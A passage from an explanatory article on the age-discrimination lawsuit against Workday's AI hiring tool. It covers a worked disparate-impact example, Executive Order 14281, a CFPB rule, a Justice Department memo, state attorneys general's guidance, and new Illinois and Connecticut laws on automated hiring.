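Suppose 30% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones advance at employers that use the tool, compared with 30% and 25% at employers that don't. The gap is 10 points with the tool and 5 without it, so the tool may account for the additional 5 points. This comparison requires the two groups of employers to be similar in other ways, and someone would have to supply the applicants' ages.

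Judge Lin will consider both the nationwide classes and the age collective at a hearing on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually. Each would have to find out whether an employer had used the AI on their application, which is difficult to do alone.

### The dispute over disparate impact

The federal government now opposes the legal theory behind the case. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to stop using disparate impact in their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The order's main argument is that the threat of liability for unequal results pushes employers to discriminate by considering race to balance their numbers.

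The CFPB followed with a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the rule removes the "effects test" from Regulation B and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The law firm Winthrop reports that the CFPB defends the rule by noting that the Supreme Court has not held that every antidiscrimination law allows such claims. Consumer advocates at NCLC say the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators, including the CFPB itself under three earlier administrations.

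The dispute over employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in a memo that the federal guidelines for enforcing disparate impact conflict with Title VII. Mills reports that in September, attorneys general from 14 states responded in joint guidance that the doctrine remains lawful and enforceable under state and federal law. They pointed to recent decisions that allowed disparate impact claims against algorithmic screening tools.

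If applicants could sue only for disparate treatment, they would have to prove why an automated system rejected them, which is much harder than proving a difference in outcomes. A company that never examined its model might also be harder to sue than one that found a bias and kept the model anyway. The federal concern about balancing has some basis, though, since a vendor could close a gap by giving each group a different pass mark. Title VII already prohibits adjusting test scores by race or sex in this way, but it allows employers to replace a criterion that excludes one group and doesn't help predict performance.

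The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that the executive order doesn't prevent private lawsuits such as Mobley's. In July 2026, a federal judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law. The order may also have little immediate effect on the federal government's own lawsuits over hiring software. Even before the order, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), although it had filed a brief supporting Mobley.

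Some states have meanwhile passed their own laws. Mills reports that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from defending against a discrimination claim by arguing that an automated tool made the decision. The state's human rights commission may consider whether an employer tested the tool for bias, but testing does not guarantee protection. From October 2027, Connecticut will also require employers to disclose such a tool's purpose and the kinds of data it uses.
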